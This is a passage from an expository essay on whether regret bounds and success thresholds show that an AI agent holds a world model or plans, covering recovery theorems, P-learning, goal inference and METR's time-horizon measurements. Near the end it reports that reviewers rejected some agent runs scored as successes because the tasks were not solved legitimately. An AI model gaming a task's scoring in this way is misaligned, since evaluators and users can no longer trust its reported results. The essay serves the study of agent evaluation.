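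The method works only if the subtasks measure the right abilities and the model understands how they fit together. Otherwise a low score may reflect bad planning. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on short tasks, which Everitt and colleagues think their results support.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern, that consistent failure may be due to lack of ability. It addresses this by reading an agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activations and checking whether its actions make sense given them. This is close to using the agent's own model as the comparator, except that the model is read from the agent's activations rather than inferred from its choices.

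An agent can score high against either comparator while being ignorant of its environment. If the robot's wrong estimate of the breakage rate counts as a limit on its ability, then the robot uses its abilities fully. Both comparators measure how well an agent uses its knowledge, so measuring how much it knows requires a comparator based on the true environment.

### Chance

If a machine restarts by itself 89% of the time, a robot with a 90% success rate at restarting it has added one percentage point, about 9% of the possible improvement. A 90% success threshold and a regret bound with δ = 0.1 both pass this robot, because neither accounts for how often the machine restarts without it. A robot that did nothing would pass the regret bound with δ = 0.11.

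One way to allow for this is to ask how unlikely the result would have been without the agent. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds the share of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the more the agent has optimised. The measure in bits is the number of times one would have to halve the space of outcomes to reach that share. If each outcome is weighted by its probability without the agent, a restarted machine scores log₂(1/0.89), or 0.17 bits, and opening the 20-position lock in 19 presses, which random pressing achieves about once in 19 trillion attempts, scores 44 bits.

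The measure scores single outcomes, so it rewards luck. On average, the robot scores 0.151 bits and a machine that nobody touches scores 0.150.

The result also depends on which baseline the tester picks. If the machine runs 89% of the time when left alone, but only 5% of the time when random button presses jam it, a robot that stands still scores 84 percentage points better than a random one. The same robot scores no better than a baseline of doing nothing.

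The premise of the agent-like structure problem contains an implicit baseline. The system steers far-away matter into a "relatively small" part of its possible states, and the natural comparison is with the whole set of those states. Beating that baseline by a huge margin does not require a world model. One reader of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* gave the example of a virus that spreads through a population and leaves everyone coughing. Another replied that immunity and vaccines would eventually stop the virus, so its steering isn't robust.

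On the bets about breakages, by contrast, it is very informative to beat chance, which wins half the time. If b is again the better side's chance of winning and w the probability that the robot backs the worse side, a robot that carries out the trials properly satisfies

V − ½ = (1 − 2w)(b − ½).

Dividing by b − ½ gives the robot's position between chance and the best possible policy, which is 1 − 2w however close the bet is. A ratio regret bound of 7.5% hardly constrained the robot on a bet of 0.52 against 0.48. If the robot must instead cover 92.5% of the distance from chance to the optimum, it can back the worse side less than 4% of the time on any bet.

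The observer can identify p even if the robot doesn't come close to the optimum. If the robot beats a coin toss on every bet, by however little, it must favour the better side on every bet. The observer can then find the median number of breakages exactly, and p to within 0.01, even though the robot randomises. A coin toss is the weakest possible comparator, but the robot must beat it on every bet, including the closest one, where even a perfect robot is only about four points ahead of chance.

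### Options that nobody takes

Decision theorists have long complained that regret depends on which options are available. Suppose a robot can repair a machine with a success rate of 0.6 or call an engineer with a success rate of 0.5. It chooses to repair, so it has no regret. If someone then adds a third option with a success rate of 0.9, the robot's regret rises to a third of the best available success rate, even though it repairs as often and as well as before.

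The problem is worse when regret guides the choice. In 1951 Savage discussed the rule of picking, under uncertainty, the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody picks can change which of the others the rule selects. In the example below, the robot doesn't know whether a fault is electrical or mechanical, and regret is additive.

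| Option | Success if electrical | Success if mechanical | Largest regret, first two options only | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the wiring | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Call an engineer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Replace the bearing | 0.10 | 0.90 | – | 0.70 |

With two options, the rule selects the wiring. When replacing the bearing becomes possible, the rule selects the engineer, although neither of the first two options has changed. Chernoff considered this unreasonable, like switching from tea to coffee on hearing that the café also has lemonade. A defender of the rule can answer that the new option does provide information, because it shows how much someone who repaired the wiring would lose if the fault were mechanical.

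An observer can't interpret a robot's choice without knowing what else the robot could have done. One who didn't know about the bearing would see the robot call an engineer and wrongly conclude that it was not minimising its largest regret.

Success thresholds have a similar difficulty, because whether a robot passes depends on how hard the environment is, as when the repair robot failed an 80% test at night. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time does so whatever other options are available, but those options affect which θ is sensible. A threshold of 0.8 is pointless when the best option works 60% of the time, and it becomes sensible once an option that works 90% of the time exists. The conditional threshold makes this explicit, since 0.8 does not apply to the robot until the new option arrives, and then the robot fails it.

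The objection is weaker against the probe of Richens and colleagues, because the goal fixes the options, which are the two opening actions and the action that counts as a trial. Giving the robot a new tool doesn't change the best possible success probability on each bet, so it doesn't change the robot's regret either.

For ordinary goals, we can learn about the options an agent rejects only from a criterion whose verdict depends on the available alternatives, a property called menu dependence. If the verdict stayed the same whatever the alternatives were, it could not put a limit on how good they are.

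## Does either criterion show that an agent plans?

If an observer can recover a breakage rate of 0.3 from a robot's bets, the robot's choices encode that rate, but this does not show that the robot plans with it. Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent plans, and they draw no conclusion about what it knows. They also do not think that planning is always necessary, since people often handle new tasks with rules of thumb or by treating them like similar tasks they have met before.

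### A look-up table can match any policy

The look-up robot passed exactly the listed goals that the planning robot passed, so changing δ, θ or the comparator can't distinguish them. In principle, a table like this could reproduce any deterministic policy, with one action for each combination of goal and history. This objection to inferring planning from competence fails only if the table is too large to exist.

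The published probes use 20 states, 5 actions and 100 trials, which gives about 200,000 bets. The table needs one bit per bet to record which side to back, so it takes up only about 25 kilobytes.

The agent needs almost no memory for the rest of the goal, because all the reasoning happens at the first action. In their proof, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that returns the agent directly to the state where the trials happen, and show that this shortcut would not improve its best chance of winning either side of the bet. Without the shortcut, a fixed rule with one action per state still gets the agent back with probability 1. Storing such a rule for each of the 20 possible destinations takes 400 entries, or about 0.1 kilobytes. The agent doesn't have to count breakages, even though the goal refers to their number, because it can follow the same rule for as long as the trials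 last.

A goal of depth 201 therefore contains one real decision, and the robot never has to look further ahead.

The table also compresses to less than two kilobytes. For any one transition, the 101 answers are a run of "more than k" followed by a run of "at most k", so seven bits are enough to record where the answer switches. Each switch point divided by 100 estimates a transition probability, so the compressed table is a world model. A robot that uses it passes every probe by comparing k with a stored number. But it has no procedure for working out, say, how to have the machine working on exactly two of the next three mornings, although the table contains all the information needed. One could call the robot at most a planner for a single kind of question.

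Richens and colleagues state their premise for every goal up to a given depth, and no table could cover all of those goals. On the two-state repair machine, a goal can list any set of acceptable state sequences for the next n steps. There are 2ⁿ sequences, and so 2^(2ⁿ) sets. For n = 9 that is about 10¹⁵⁴ goals, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the proof uses only the bets, so its conclusion also holds for a robot with a 25-kilobyte table and therefore can't show that an agent plans.

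### Altair's limit on size

Altair responds to the look-up table by limiting description length, the number of bits needed to write down a policy's mechanism. In Altair's sketch, the policy observes one bit at each step, and a table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so the number of rows doubles with every step. With one bit per row, a gigabyte holds a complete table for 31 steps, and a terabyte, a thousand times as much, holds one for 41. A policy that fits into a gigabyte and performs well for 100 steps therefore can't be a complete table.

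Altair then supposes that there is a measure of agent structure, a number from 0 to 1. An ideal agent scores 1. A look-up table perhaps scores 0, and he suspects that most other policies score close to 0 too. As the run time grows, the permitted shortfall from ideal performance shrinks and the length limit tightens, he expects the policies that remain to have more and more agent structure. He would like a theorem of the form

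structure ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε depends on the run time, the shortfall and the length limit. Someone who knew the size of a neural network, how long it had run and how well it had done could then say how agent-like it must be inside.

The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1. It is informative only if ε falls towards zero as the run time grows and the shortfall shrinks, and Altair allows that it may not. Some policies might perform perfectly forever without any agent structure, or whether ε falls towards zero might depend on which limit is taken first.

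This isn't yet a conjecture, because Altair says what type of object each ingredient is, but not which object. The measure of structure, for example, is a function that gives each policy a number from 0 to 1, but nobody has said which function. The performance measure and the classes of policies and environments are also unspecified. His team hoped to define the measure of structure with algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest programs that produce a given object and might offer a way to count the bits that separate one algorithm from another.

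A length limit also does not rule out short rules that happen to work. In a maze without loops, a robot that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end. The rule fits into a few lines of code, and if the only goal is to get out eventually, it has zero regret at any run time. Altair therefore wants a diverse class of environments. He also suggests diversity as an alternative to the length limit, since any finite table may lack the rows it needs for some larger class of environments, while a real agent might still cope.

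### Reading the agent's value estimates

Researchers can also look for a model inside the agent. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) do this for model-free agents that store Q-values, like the Q-learning agent at the service station. Each Q-value estimates the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less.

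In the Bellman equation, an action's Q-value is the average worth of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. A state's worth is the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of continuing. Training normally uses experience of the environment to solve this equation for the Q-values. Letcher and colleagues instead take the Q-values, the policy and the rewards as given and solve for the probabilities, a procedure they call P-learning.

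Suppose the repair robot earns 1 for each step that ends with a working machine, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. It calls an engineer when the machine is broken and repairs it when it is working. Arriving at a working machine is then worth 8.35 and arriving at a broken one 7.43. If the robot's Q-value for repairing a broken machine is 7.98, the probability p that the repair works satisfies

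7.98 = 8.35p + 7.43(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.6. The robot never repairs a broken machine, so its actions would have shown only that calling is better. The Q-value of the option it rejects provides the missing number.

One equation is enough here because the two probabilities add up to 1. With more states there are more unknowns, and each additional goal supplies another equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that when outcomes are random, having as many goals as states is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If each action's outcome is certain, one goal is almost always enough. But with random outcomes and at least four states, different environments can have the same Q-values for a single reward under every policy and discount rate.

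P-learning assumes that the agent's Q-values are accurate, which is different from assuming that the agent is competent. A robot could follow a terrible policy and estimate exactly how badly it will do, and P-learning would still recover the right probabilities. The method doesn't need a regret bound, a success threshold, or the long bets. But the observer must be able to read the agent's internal estimates, whereas the recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's actions.

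In experiments, P-learning worked with fewer goals than the theorems require. One agent learned to move the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for goals the agent had never practised, such as reaching a certain joint velocity. These policies were nearly optimal. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

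The researchers' algorithm did the planning in this experiment. The agent's Q-values contained enough information to reach a new joint velocity, but the experiment does not show that the agent used them to do so.

It is also unclear how much of the extracted model was in the agent. With too few goals, the Bellman equation has many solutions, so some of the accuracy may come from the neural network that the researchers fitted to solve it. Richens and colleagues raise the same doubt about classifiers that read features from a network's activations, since the model could be in the agent, the classifier or the combination. Two agents learned to drive a simulated car, one with goals about position and the other with goals about velocity. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so their errors may come from a shared training or extraction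 procedure.

Direct evidence of planning has to come from another method, such as examining the agent's internal states. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes plans from the memory cells of a model-free agent trained on a puzzle game. The plan in a single layer of the network was sometimes a complete solution to the level and sometimes had the right overall shape with a few wrong steps, perhaps because the agent was still planning and trying variations. The paper calls its evidence suggestive of search. If that is correct, ordinary training can produce an agent that plans, but the paper gives no reason to think that every agent with the same success rate must plan.

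To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers usually alter the feature and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed to match. In the repair robot, they could raise the stored breakage rate from 0.3 to 0.6 and see whether the robot's switch point moves from 30 to 60 and whether its choices on other goals change accordingly. Richens and colleagues object that requiring this consistency amounts to assuming low regret under interventions, which, by Richens and Everitt's theorem, already implies that the agent has a causal model. Using the test to prove that the agent has a model therefore risks being circular. The objection is much weaker if an observer has already found a model and wants to know whether the agent uses it.

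### Why the goal has to be known

Both criteria measure success at a goal, so an observer who doesn't know the goal can't apply either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. They model an agent as a reward function, which represents its goal, and a decision rule that turns the reward function into a policy. They call the decision rule a planner, but it can be any function, including a fixed table or a set of biases, so a planner in their sense need not use a world model.

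Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some decision rule turns that reward into that policy. One such rule ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't exclude any goal, even if the observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

Preferring simple explanations of a policy doesn't identify the agent's true goal. Any explanation has to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description, and several absurd explanations are barely longer than that. The agent might want nothing and follow its policy regardless, want only to take the actions it takes, or want to avoid exactly those actions and always choose the worst option by its own standards. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule also leaves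 the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so the explanation that an agent competently pursues a goal is about as simple as the explanation that it has the opposite goal and always chooses what serves it worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A critic can reply that the shortest description of a complicated policy may well be a goal and a sensible decision rule, just as the laws of physics are much shorter than a record of everything they predict. Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the original.

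If nobody specifies the goal, neither criterion rules out any policy. Every policy has zero regret on the goal of doing what that policy does, and meets any success threshold on that goal, including θ = 1. For example, a robot that loses every bet it makes about breakages has very high regret if its goal is to win the bets, but zero regret if its goal is to lose them.

An observer can learn more from a goal-conditioned agent, because they can set one goal after another and record the policy that results. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this reveals the decision rule one goal at a time, but only if the agent adopts the goals it receives. Even a complete record of the decision rule would not show how the agent computes it, because a lookup table could compute the same function.

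### Planners that fail

A system can also plan and still do badly. *Unsuccessful agents*, another entry in Dovetail's wiki, describes four situations in which an agent with a real planning structure can't achieve its goals:

- It has no inputs or outputs, so it is cut off from its environment.
- It can observe and act, but not observe the things that matter to its goals.
- None of the models it can form comes close to describing its environment.
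- An adversary works out what the agent wants and brings about the opposite.

Dovetail thinks that a good definition should still classify such systems as agents.

The two criteria can give different results for these agents. An agent that is cut off fails any success threshold unless its goal comes about by itself, but its regret is zero because no policy could do better from the same position. An agent that can't see what matters also has zero regret if it does as well as its sensors allow and the comparator has the same sensors. Its regret may be large if the comparator sees everything. The other two agents can fail both criteria.

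For example, suppose the repair robot has an accurate model of the machine and the building but doesn't know that a saboteur locks whichever door it heads for first. It compares its options, heads for the engineer's office and succeeds only 10% of the time. A robot that pretended to head for the workshop and then went to the office would succeed 90% of the time. The planning robot has a regret of 89% and fails a threshold of 0.8, while a simple robot that always happened to head for the workshop first would pass both tests.

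### What might force an agent to plan

A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no theorem showing that a competent agent must plan or search. Nayebi shows that agents with low average regret must have several internal structures, but not that they must plan. Such a theorem would need a further premise, perhaps that the agent meets new goals at run time, has little memory or has little time to compute.

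Success on new goals is not enough to show that an agent plans. Suppose a robot moves around a building with 20 rooms, with five possible moves in each, and every move always works. The robot receives a list of rooms to visit in a fixed order, and a deadline. It needs only a table of 400 entries, which gives the best move from each room towards each destination, and a pointer to the next room on the list. It then has zero regret on every list, including lists nobody had thought of when the table was written. Agents can also handle new goals by recombining stored values. Letcher and colleagues mention successor features, a method that separates what a policy leads to from how much each outcome is worth, so that an agent can reuse what it has learned when the reward changes. This works only for rewards that are weighted sums of features the agent already tracks.

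These methods work because the goals divide into independent parts. If the robot may visit the rooms in any order, the parts interact. Suppose the rooms are along a corridor, and the robot has to visit the rooms three doors to its left, two doors to its right and six doors to its right. A robot that always goes to the nearest required room it hasn't visited takes 15 moves, while going left first takes 12. With a deadline of 12 moves, this robot always fails although the best policy always succeeds, so the robot violates every regret bound below 1 and every success threshold. With a deadline of 15 moves, it satisfies all of them.

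A table of the best moves now needs an entry for each current room and each set of rooms still to visit. For 20 rooms, that is about 21 million entries, or 6 megabytes. For 60 rooms, the table would be about 20 million terabytes, while a map of the building would fit into a few hundred bytes. A robot with a gigabyte of memory that had low regret on all such lists would have to work out its moves from something much smaller than the table.

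Limiting the agent's computing time has the opposite effect, because an agent that has to act immediately is more likely to rely on stored answers. Looking up an answer takes almost no time, whereas every known method that always finds the shortest tour can take time that grows exponentially with the number of rooms. A premise that forces planning would therefore have to limit memory and allow plenty of time. Altair's length limit does this, because a short program can run for a very long time.

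Letcher and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and others that supports the same conclusion. In some families of environments, the transition model needs an exponentially smaller circuit than the optimal Q-values do, so a small agent could store the model but not the Q-values. However, an agent only has to rank its actions, which may be easier than computing their values. Circuit size also reflects the amount of computation, so working out the values from the model might take an extremely long time.

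A regret bound suits such a premise better than a success threshold. Suppose each move in the building carries a 2% risk that the robot breaks down for good. Even the best possible robot completes a 60-move tour only 30% of the time. A conditional threshold of 0.8 applies only to lists that the robot can complete in 11 moves or fewer, which tend to be short enough for a modest table to handle. A threshold of 0.1 applies to tours of up to 113 moves, but a robot can also meet it by taking 113 moves on a tour that needs 12. A ratio regret bound of 10% allows at most five wasted moves on a list of any length.

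Even if an agent had low regret, little memory and plenty of time, this would show only that it computes its choices from some kind of compact description. To show that it plans, one would have to prove that no short program can choose well without using a world model to compare outcomes. Proving that no program of a certain size can do a task is usually much harder than finding one that can. The proof would also need a precise definition of planning, which Altair's sketch does not yet provide.

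## Can either criterion be met on every goal, and checked?

Most of the theorems above assume an agent that meets a criterion on a whole family of goals. If outcomes are random, no agent meets a fixed success threshold on every goal. Even the best robot keeps the repair machine working for 21 steps in a row less than 1% of the time, so no robot meets a threshold of 0.01 on that goal. A regret bound adjusts for how hard a goal is, so a perfect agent meets it on every goal. It is less obvious whether an imperfect agent can.

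### How small losses build up

Lu and colleagues consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. They argue that if such a policy isn't optimal, then for every δ below 1, its regret exceeds δ on some goal, possibly a very deep one.

The proof repeats a goal on which the policy does worse than it could. For example, when the goal is to have the machine working at the next step, the robot that always attempts the repair succeeds with probability 0.6, although 0.9 is possible. Suppose the robot must now achieve this goal N times, with the machine breaking down again between rounds, and fails overall if it fails any round. The machine is certain to break down again eventually, so the robot's success probability is 0.6^N and the best possible is 0.9^N. The robot's regret is therefore 56% on two rounds and 91% on six. Smaller mistakes take more rounds to add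 up. A robot that randomises and makes the wrong choice 3% of the time has a regret of 1% on one round and 50% on 69 rounds.

A conditional threshold is easier for this last robot to meet. With θ = 0.7, the threshold applies to goals of at most three rounds, because even the best policy completes four rounds only 66% of the time. The robot completes three rounds with probability 0.707, so it passes, and longer versions of the goal can't make it fail.

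The proof has a gap, though, because it assumes that the robot acts in each round as it would if that round were the whole goal. The goal is an input to the policy, so a robot could repair when asked for one round and call an engineer when asked for six. For the policies that the proposition covers, a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Consider the goal "repair the machine while it is broken, then later call an engineer while it is broken". A policy with memory can achieve this with probability 1. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same action every time it finds the machine broken, so it never succeeds, and its regret is already 100% at depth 2.

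Neither argument applies to agents with memory. In their discussion, Lu and colleagues extend the claim to any non-optimal agent, which is too strong. Suppose a robot with memory acts optimally on every goal except "working at the next step", where it attempts the repair. Its regret is one third on that goal and zero on all others, so it meets a bound of δ = 0.34 at every depth.

That robot is artificial, since real agents tend to fall short because their estimates are wrong. For real agents, the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues is a better argument than repetition. A deterministic agent that met the same bound at every depth would have to encode every transition probability exactly, but an agent that learned from a finite amount of random data almost never has the exact values. This obstacle disappears if every action has a certain outcome, because the probabilities are then all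 0 or 1 and an agent can learn them perfectly.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues conclude that testers should stop requiring competence on every goal and instead examine one transition at a time. Their probe uses the same trials as before, but the robot now bets on an exact number of breakages. It bets on exactly r breakages in n trials, in any order, by calling an engineer first, or on exactly r + 1 by repairing first.

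The two probabilities share most of their factors. Dividing one by the other gives

P(r + 1 breakages) / P(r breakages) = (n − r)p / ((r + 1)(1 − p)).

This ratio is above 1 exactly when p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). A perfect robot therefore repairs first while (r + 1)/(n + 1) is below p and calls first once it is above. With p = 0.3 and n = 100, it switches at r = 30, so the observer can infer that p lies between 30/101 and 31/101. The estimate is the midpoint, (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), or 0.302.

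If the robot has a regret of up to δ, each choice still limits p. A robot that calls first must have P(r) ≥ (1 − δ)P(r + 1), which rearranges to

p ≤ (r + 1) / (n + 1 − δ(n − r)).

A robot that repairs first must satisfy the mirror image, p ≥ (1 − δ)(r + 1)/(n + 1 − δ(r + 1)). From these inequalities, Lu and colleagues prove that for a deterministic agent with δ below 1/2, the error of the estimate is at most

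1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

They present this as an improvement on the bound for cumulative bets ("at most k" against "more than k"), since 1/n shrinks faster than 1/√n. The table compares the two probes for p = 0.3. The "actual" columns give the largest error the regret bound allows.

| Regret bound δ | Trials | Exact counts, formula | Exact counts, actual | Cumulative bets, formula | Cumulative bets, actual |
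|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

The new formula is better when δ is small and there are few trials, but cumulative bets are the more precise test in every row. The formula for cumulative bets looks worse only because Chebyshev's inequality is loose. Bets on exact counts are less precise because neighbouring counts are almost equally likely. With 100 trials, 29 breakages are only 6% more likely than 28, so a robot with a regret bound of 10% may bet on either. More trials bring the probabilities of neighbouring counts even closer together, and the error from δ never goes away.

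The certification procedure also needs the true transition probability p as an input. It records the robot's first action on all n bets, derives upper and lower limits on p from those actions, and certifies the transition only if the true p satisfies all of them. For example, the robot that believes the breakage rate is 20% calls first at r = 20, which with δ = 0.1 implies that p is at most 0.226. The true value is 0.3, so the transition fails. A robot that switched at 30 would pass.

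Lu and colleagues say that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements could supply the true value, and that the estimate comes only from the agent's choices. The procedure is therefore an audit, useful to a tester who knows the environment and wants to find where the agent's implicit model agrees with it. An observer can't use it to learn anything new about the machine. In experiments, certified transitions had smaller errors than uncertified ones, but the filter guarantees most of that difference because it rejects any transition whose true value is far from the agent's. The filter also uses only first actions, so a robot could be certified for betting well and then perform badly in the trials.

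Lu and colleagues illustrated the use of the audit in a maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent planned its route with a model it had learned from limited experience. It fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

### Models that cover only what an agent can do

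The recovery theorem of Khetarpal and colleagues covers only the actions an agent can reliably carry out, and it limits the comparator in the same way. Regret is measured against the best agent limited to the same actions, so a robot with low regret may know nothing about the actions it can't perform.

Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that a partial model can reduce the computation needed for planning. Suppose a task requires one specific sequence of five actions. A search that picks at random among ten actions at each step needs 100,000 attempts on average, while a search among three workable actions needs 243. If the three leave out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds. They therefore give the missing actions a small probability and adjust it automatically. In this example, the adjustment multiplies the number of attempts by at most about 35, which keeps the total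 far below 100,000.

The researchers used a language model to predict the results of actions in a simulated block-moving task, then searched through its predictions. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no reward within its budget of four simulations. A search over only the actions that a language model judged workable needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished the task in about five steps. With seven blocks, the restricted search still earned more reward in the simulator, 0.21 against −0.84, though its results varied widely over only four runs. The experiment supports the claim about search but doesn't test the recovery theorem, because the researchers supplied the model instead of extracting it from a competent agent's choices.

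### Checking a threshold

A tester can check a success threshold by having the agent attempt the goal repeatedly. If it succeeds in 80% of 250 independent trials, its true success rate is within about 5 percentage points of that, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. A tester who only wants to know whether the rate exceeds the threshold θ may need fewer. An agent with a success rate below 80% has less than a 5% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row, so 14 straight successes are good evidence that its rate is at least 80%. The same test for a 99% threshold takes 299 straight successes.

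This requires trials that resemble the conditions in which the agent will operate and a reliable way to tell whether each one succeeded, but it doesn't require knowing how the environment works or how well anyone else could do. Running 250 trials on each of 1,000 goals takes 250,000 trials. Testing only a sample of the goals takes fewer, but it checks only average performance.

### Checking a regret bound

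A tester needs both V and V* to measure regret, and uncertainty in either makes the result less precise. Suppose the tester estimates the robot's success rate, V, at 0.8 from 250 trials, and V* at 0.9 from 250 trials of a policy known to be optimal. The estimated regret is 11%, but the true value could be between about 4% and 18%.

Usually, nobody has an optimal policy to run, and testers use a stand-in:

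- A planner can calculate V* exactly if the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, as in the 20-state experiment of Richens and colleagues.
- The best agent available can serve as the comparator, like the antagonist in PAIRED.
- A human can set the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees, including the two models that lead its index of capabilities.

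A weak stand-in makes regret look smaller than it is. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the best human 85%, its regret appears to be 6%, even if a better policy would succeed 90% of the time. Once an agent outperforms its stand-in, the comparison no longer limits its true regret. For a safe check, the tester needs an upper limit on V*, perhaps from a comparator that can see hidden parts of the state. The crudest upper limit is 1, so an agent that succeeds at least 90% of the time has a regret of at most 10%, whatever V* is.

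The number of trials needed becomes a serious problem when V* is small. A tester needs about 384(1 − p)/p trials to estimate a success rate p to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence.

| Bet or goal | Success rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | 0.8 | about 100 |
| Closest cumulative bet | about 0.5 | about 400 |
| Likeliest exact count in 100 trials | 0.087 | about 4,000 |
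| Likeliest exact count in 10,000 trials | 0.0087 | about 44,000 |
| Ten breakages in a row | 6 in a million | about 64 million |

Each attempt at the fourth goal includes 10,000 calls to an engineer. The last row is one of the two-branch goals that gave precise estimates of p, so the most informative bets under a regret bound can be the hardest to check.

A tester who knows p can skip the trials by calculating both sides of a bet and seeing which one the agent chooses. Lu and colleagues' procedure works this way, which is why they need the true value of p.

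An observer who assumes low regret without checking it can arrive at a false model. The robot that always attempts the repair has a regret of one third. An observer who assumes that its regret is at most 10% must believe that repairing works at least 90% as often as calling. The smallest change to the true success rates that fits this belief moves each by about 0.11, raising repairing from 0.6 to 0.71 and lowering calling from 0.9 to 0.79. The robot's choices do not reveal the observer's mistake. Lu and colleagues prove a general version for goals that take n steps. If an agent's true regret is more than γ, any model in which its regret is at most δ must misstate the outcome probabilities of some action by at least (γ − δ)V*/((2 − δ)n).

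### Time horizons

The best-known threshold measure for AI systems comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines p(t) as the agent's average success rate on tasks that take people a time t, and the horizon for a threshold q as the t at which p(t) = q. The threshold stays fixed, and the horizon measures how difficult tasks can become before the agent's success rate drops below it.

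METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. Typically about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's figure instead because it couldn't obtain valid timings. The AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

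The measure differs from the success threshold in the theorems because it averages over tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore fell below a 50% threshold on a large share of these tasks, even though its average over them met the threshold. Six runs also give little information about any single task. Even six successes out of six show only that the success rate is at least about 61%, with 95% confidence.

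The choice of θ greatly changes the time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's May 2026 risk report, which put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success (range 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours for 80%. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through those two points, would reach 99% at tasks of about 45 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

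Long time horizons are also hard to measure. The range for 12 hours is wide because the suite contains few tasks of that length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the longest tasks are also more likely to have guessed human times. METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling time changed by less than 10%.

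Success can be hard to judge. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had not solved the task legitimately. Excluding those runs would lower a measured success rate of 50% to 42% or less.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Nguyen and Fithian estimate how hard tasks are for AI systems and find that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

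METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve rapidly on some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgment. When models designed evaluations, METR staff judged none of them useful.

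### What a time horizon implies about an agent's insides

A long time horizon shows that an agent has a lot of information about its tasks. Typing at random would almost never produce a working program, and METR limits each run's length, like the deadline on the lock, so an agent can't succeed by trying every possibility.

The form this information takes is much harder to determine. The recovery theorems depend on pairs of opposite outcomes, where an agent's choice to back one gives information about the other. METR's tasks have no such pairs, and the scoring program doesn't compare the agent's method with the alternatives. An agent that solves half of the 12-hour tasks by a clumsy method has the same horizon as one that solves half by the best method available. The horizon gives a minimum success rate for whatever the agent does, as the threshold did for the robot that always repaired the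 working machine.

When every step must succeed, even a low success threshold implies a high success rate per step. If an agent cannot retry any step of a 100-step task, a 50% success rate on the task implies an average of more than 99% per step. Software tasks seldom work like this. The agent can run its program, see it fail and correct it, so its success may depend as much on recovering from errors as on avoiding them.

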